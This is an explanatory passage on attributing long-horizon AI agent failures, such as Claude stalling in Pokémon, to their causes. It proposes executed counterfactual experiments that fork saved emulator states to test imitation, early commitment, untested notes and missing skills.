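Reading more logs won't settle how much each explanation contributes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labels based on finished runs can't distinguish a cause from something that occurs alongside it. This applies to the 47 OdysseyArena runs and to the estimate by Sinha and colleagues that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble self-conditioning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a category for early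 mistakes that an agent later reuses as if they were correct. Claude's behavior in Mt. Moon fits that category, but the label doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without the mistake.

A better test would save the exact state of a stalled run, change one thing and let several copies continue.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Replace the record of failed attempts with neutral text and keep the notes | The agent tries something new |
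| Early commitment | Plant the same false assumption early in some runs and later in others | The early assumption lasts longer |
| Untested notes | Correct one false line and keep everything else | The agent soon makes progress |
| Missing skill | Clear the history and notes in some copies, and supply the missing rule in others | Only the copies with the rule make progress |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes similar experiments, including one that varies the delay between learning a fact and needing it, which could show how many stalls come from forgetting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to another place, such as a user's message, without changing the wording. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, which suggests that they are less critical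 of a claim when it appears to be their own.

The copies have to start from the same state, which can be hard to ensure. In one test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, restored copies behaved differently from the original run in up to 20 of 24 cases because the saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Pokémon suits such experiments because an emulator can save the whole game. A developer could run ten unchanged copies of a stalled game and ten copies with each of three changes, for 500 steps per copy. That would take 20,000 steps, less than half the number Claude Opus 4.5 took while stalled in Silph Co.
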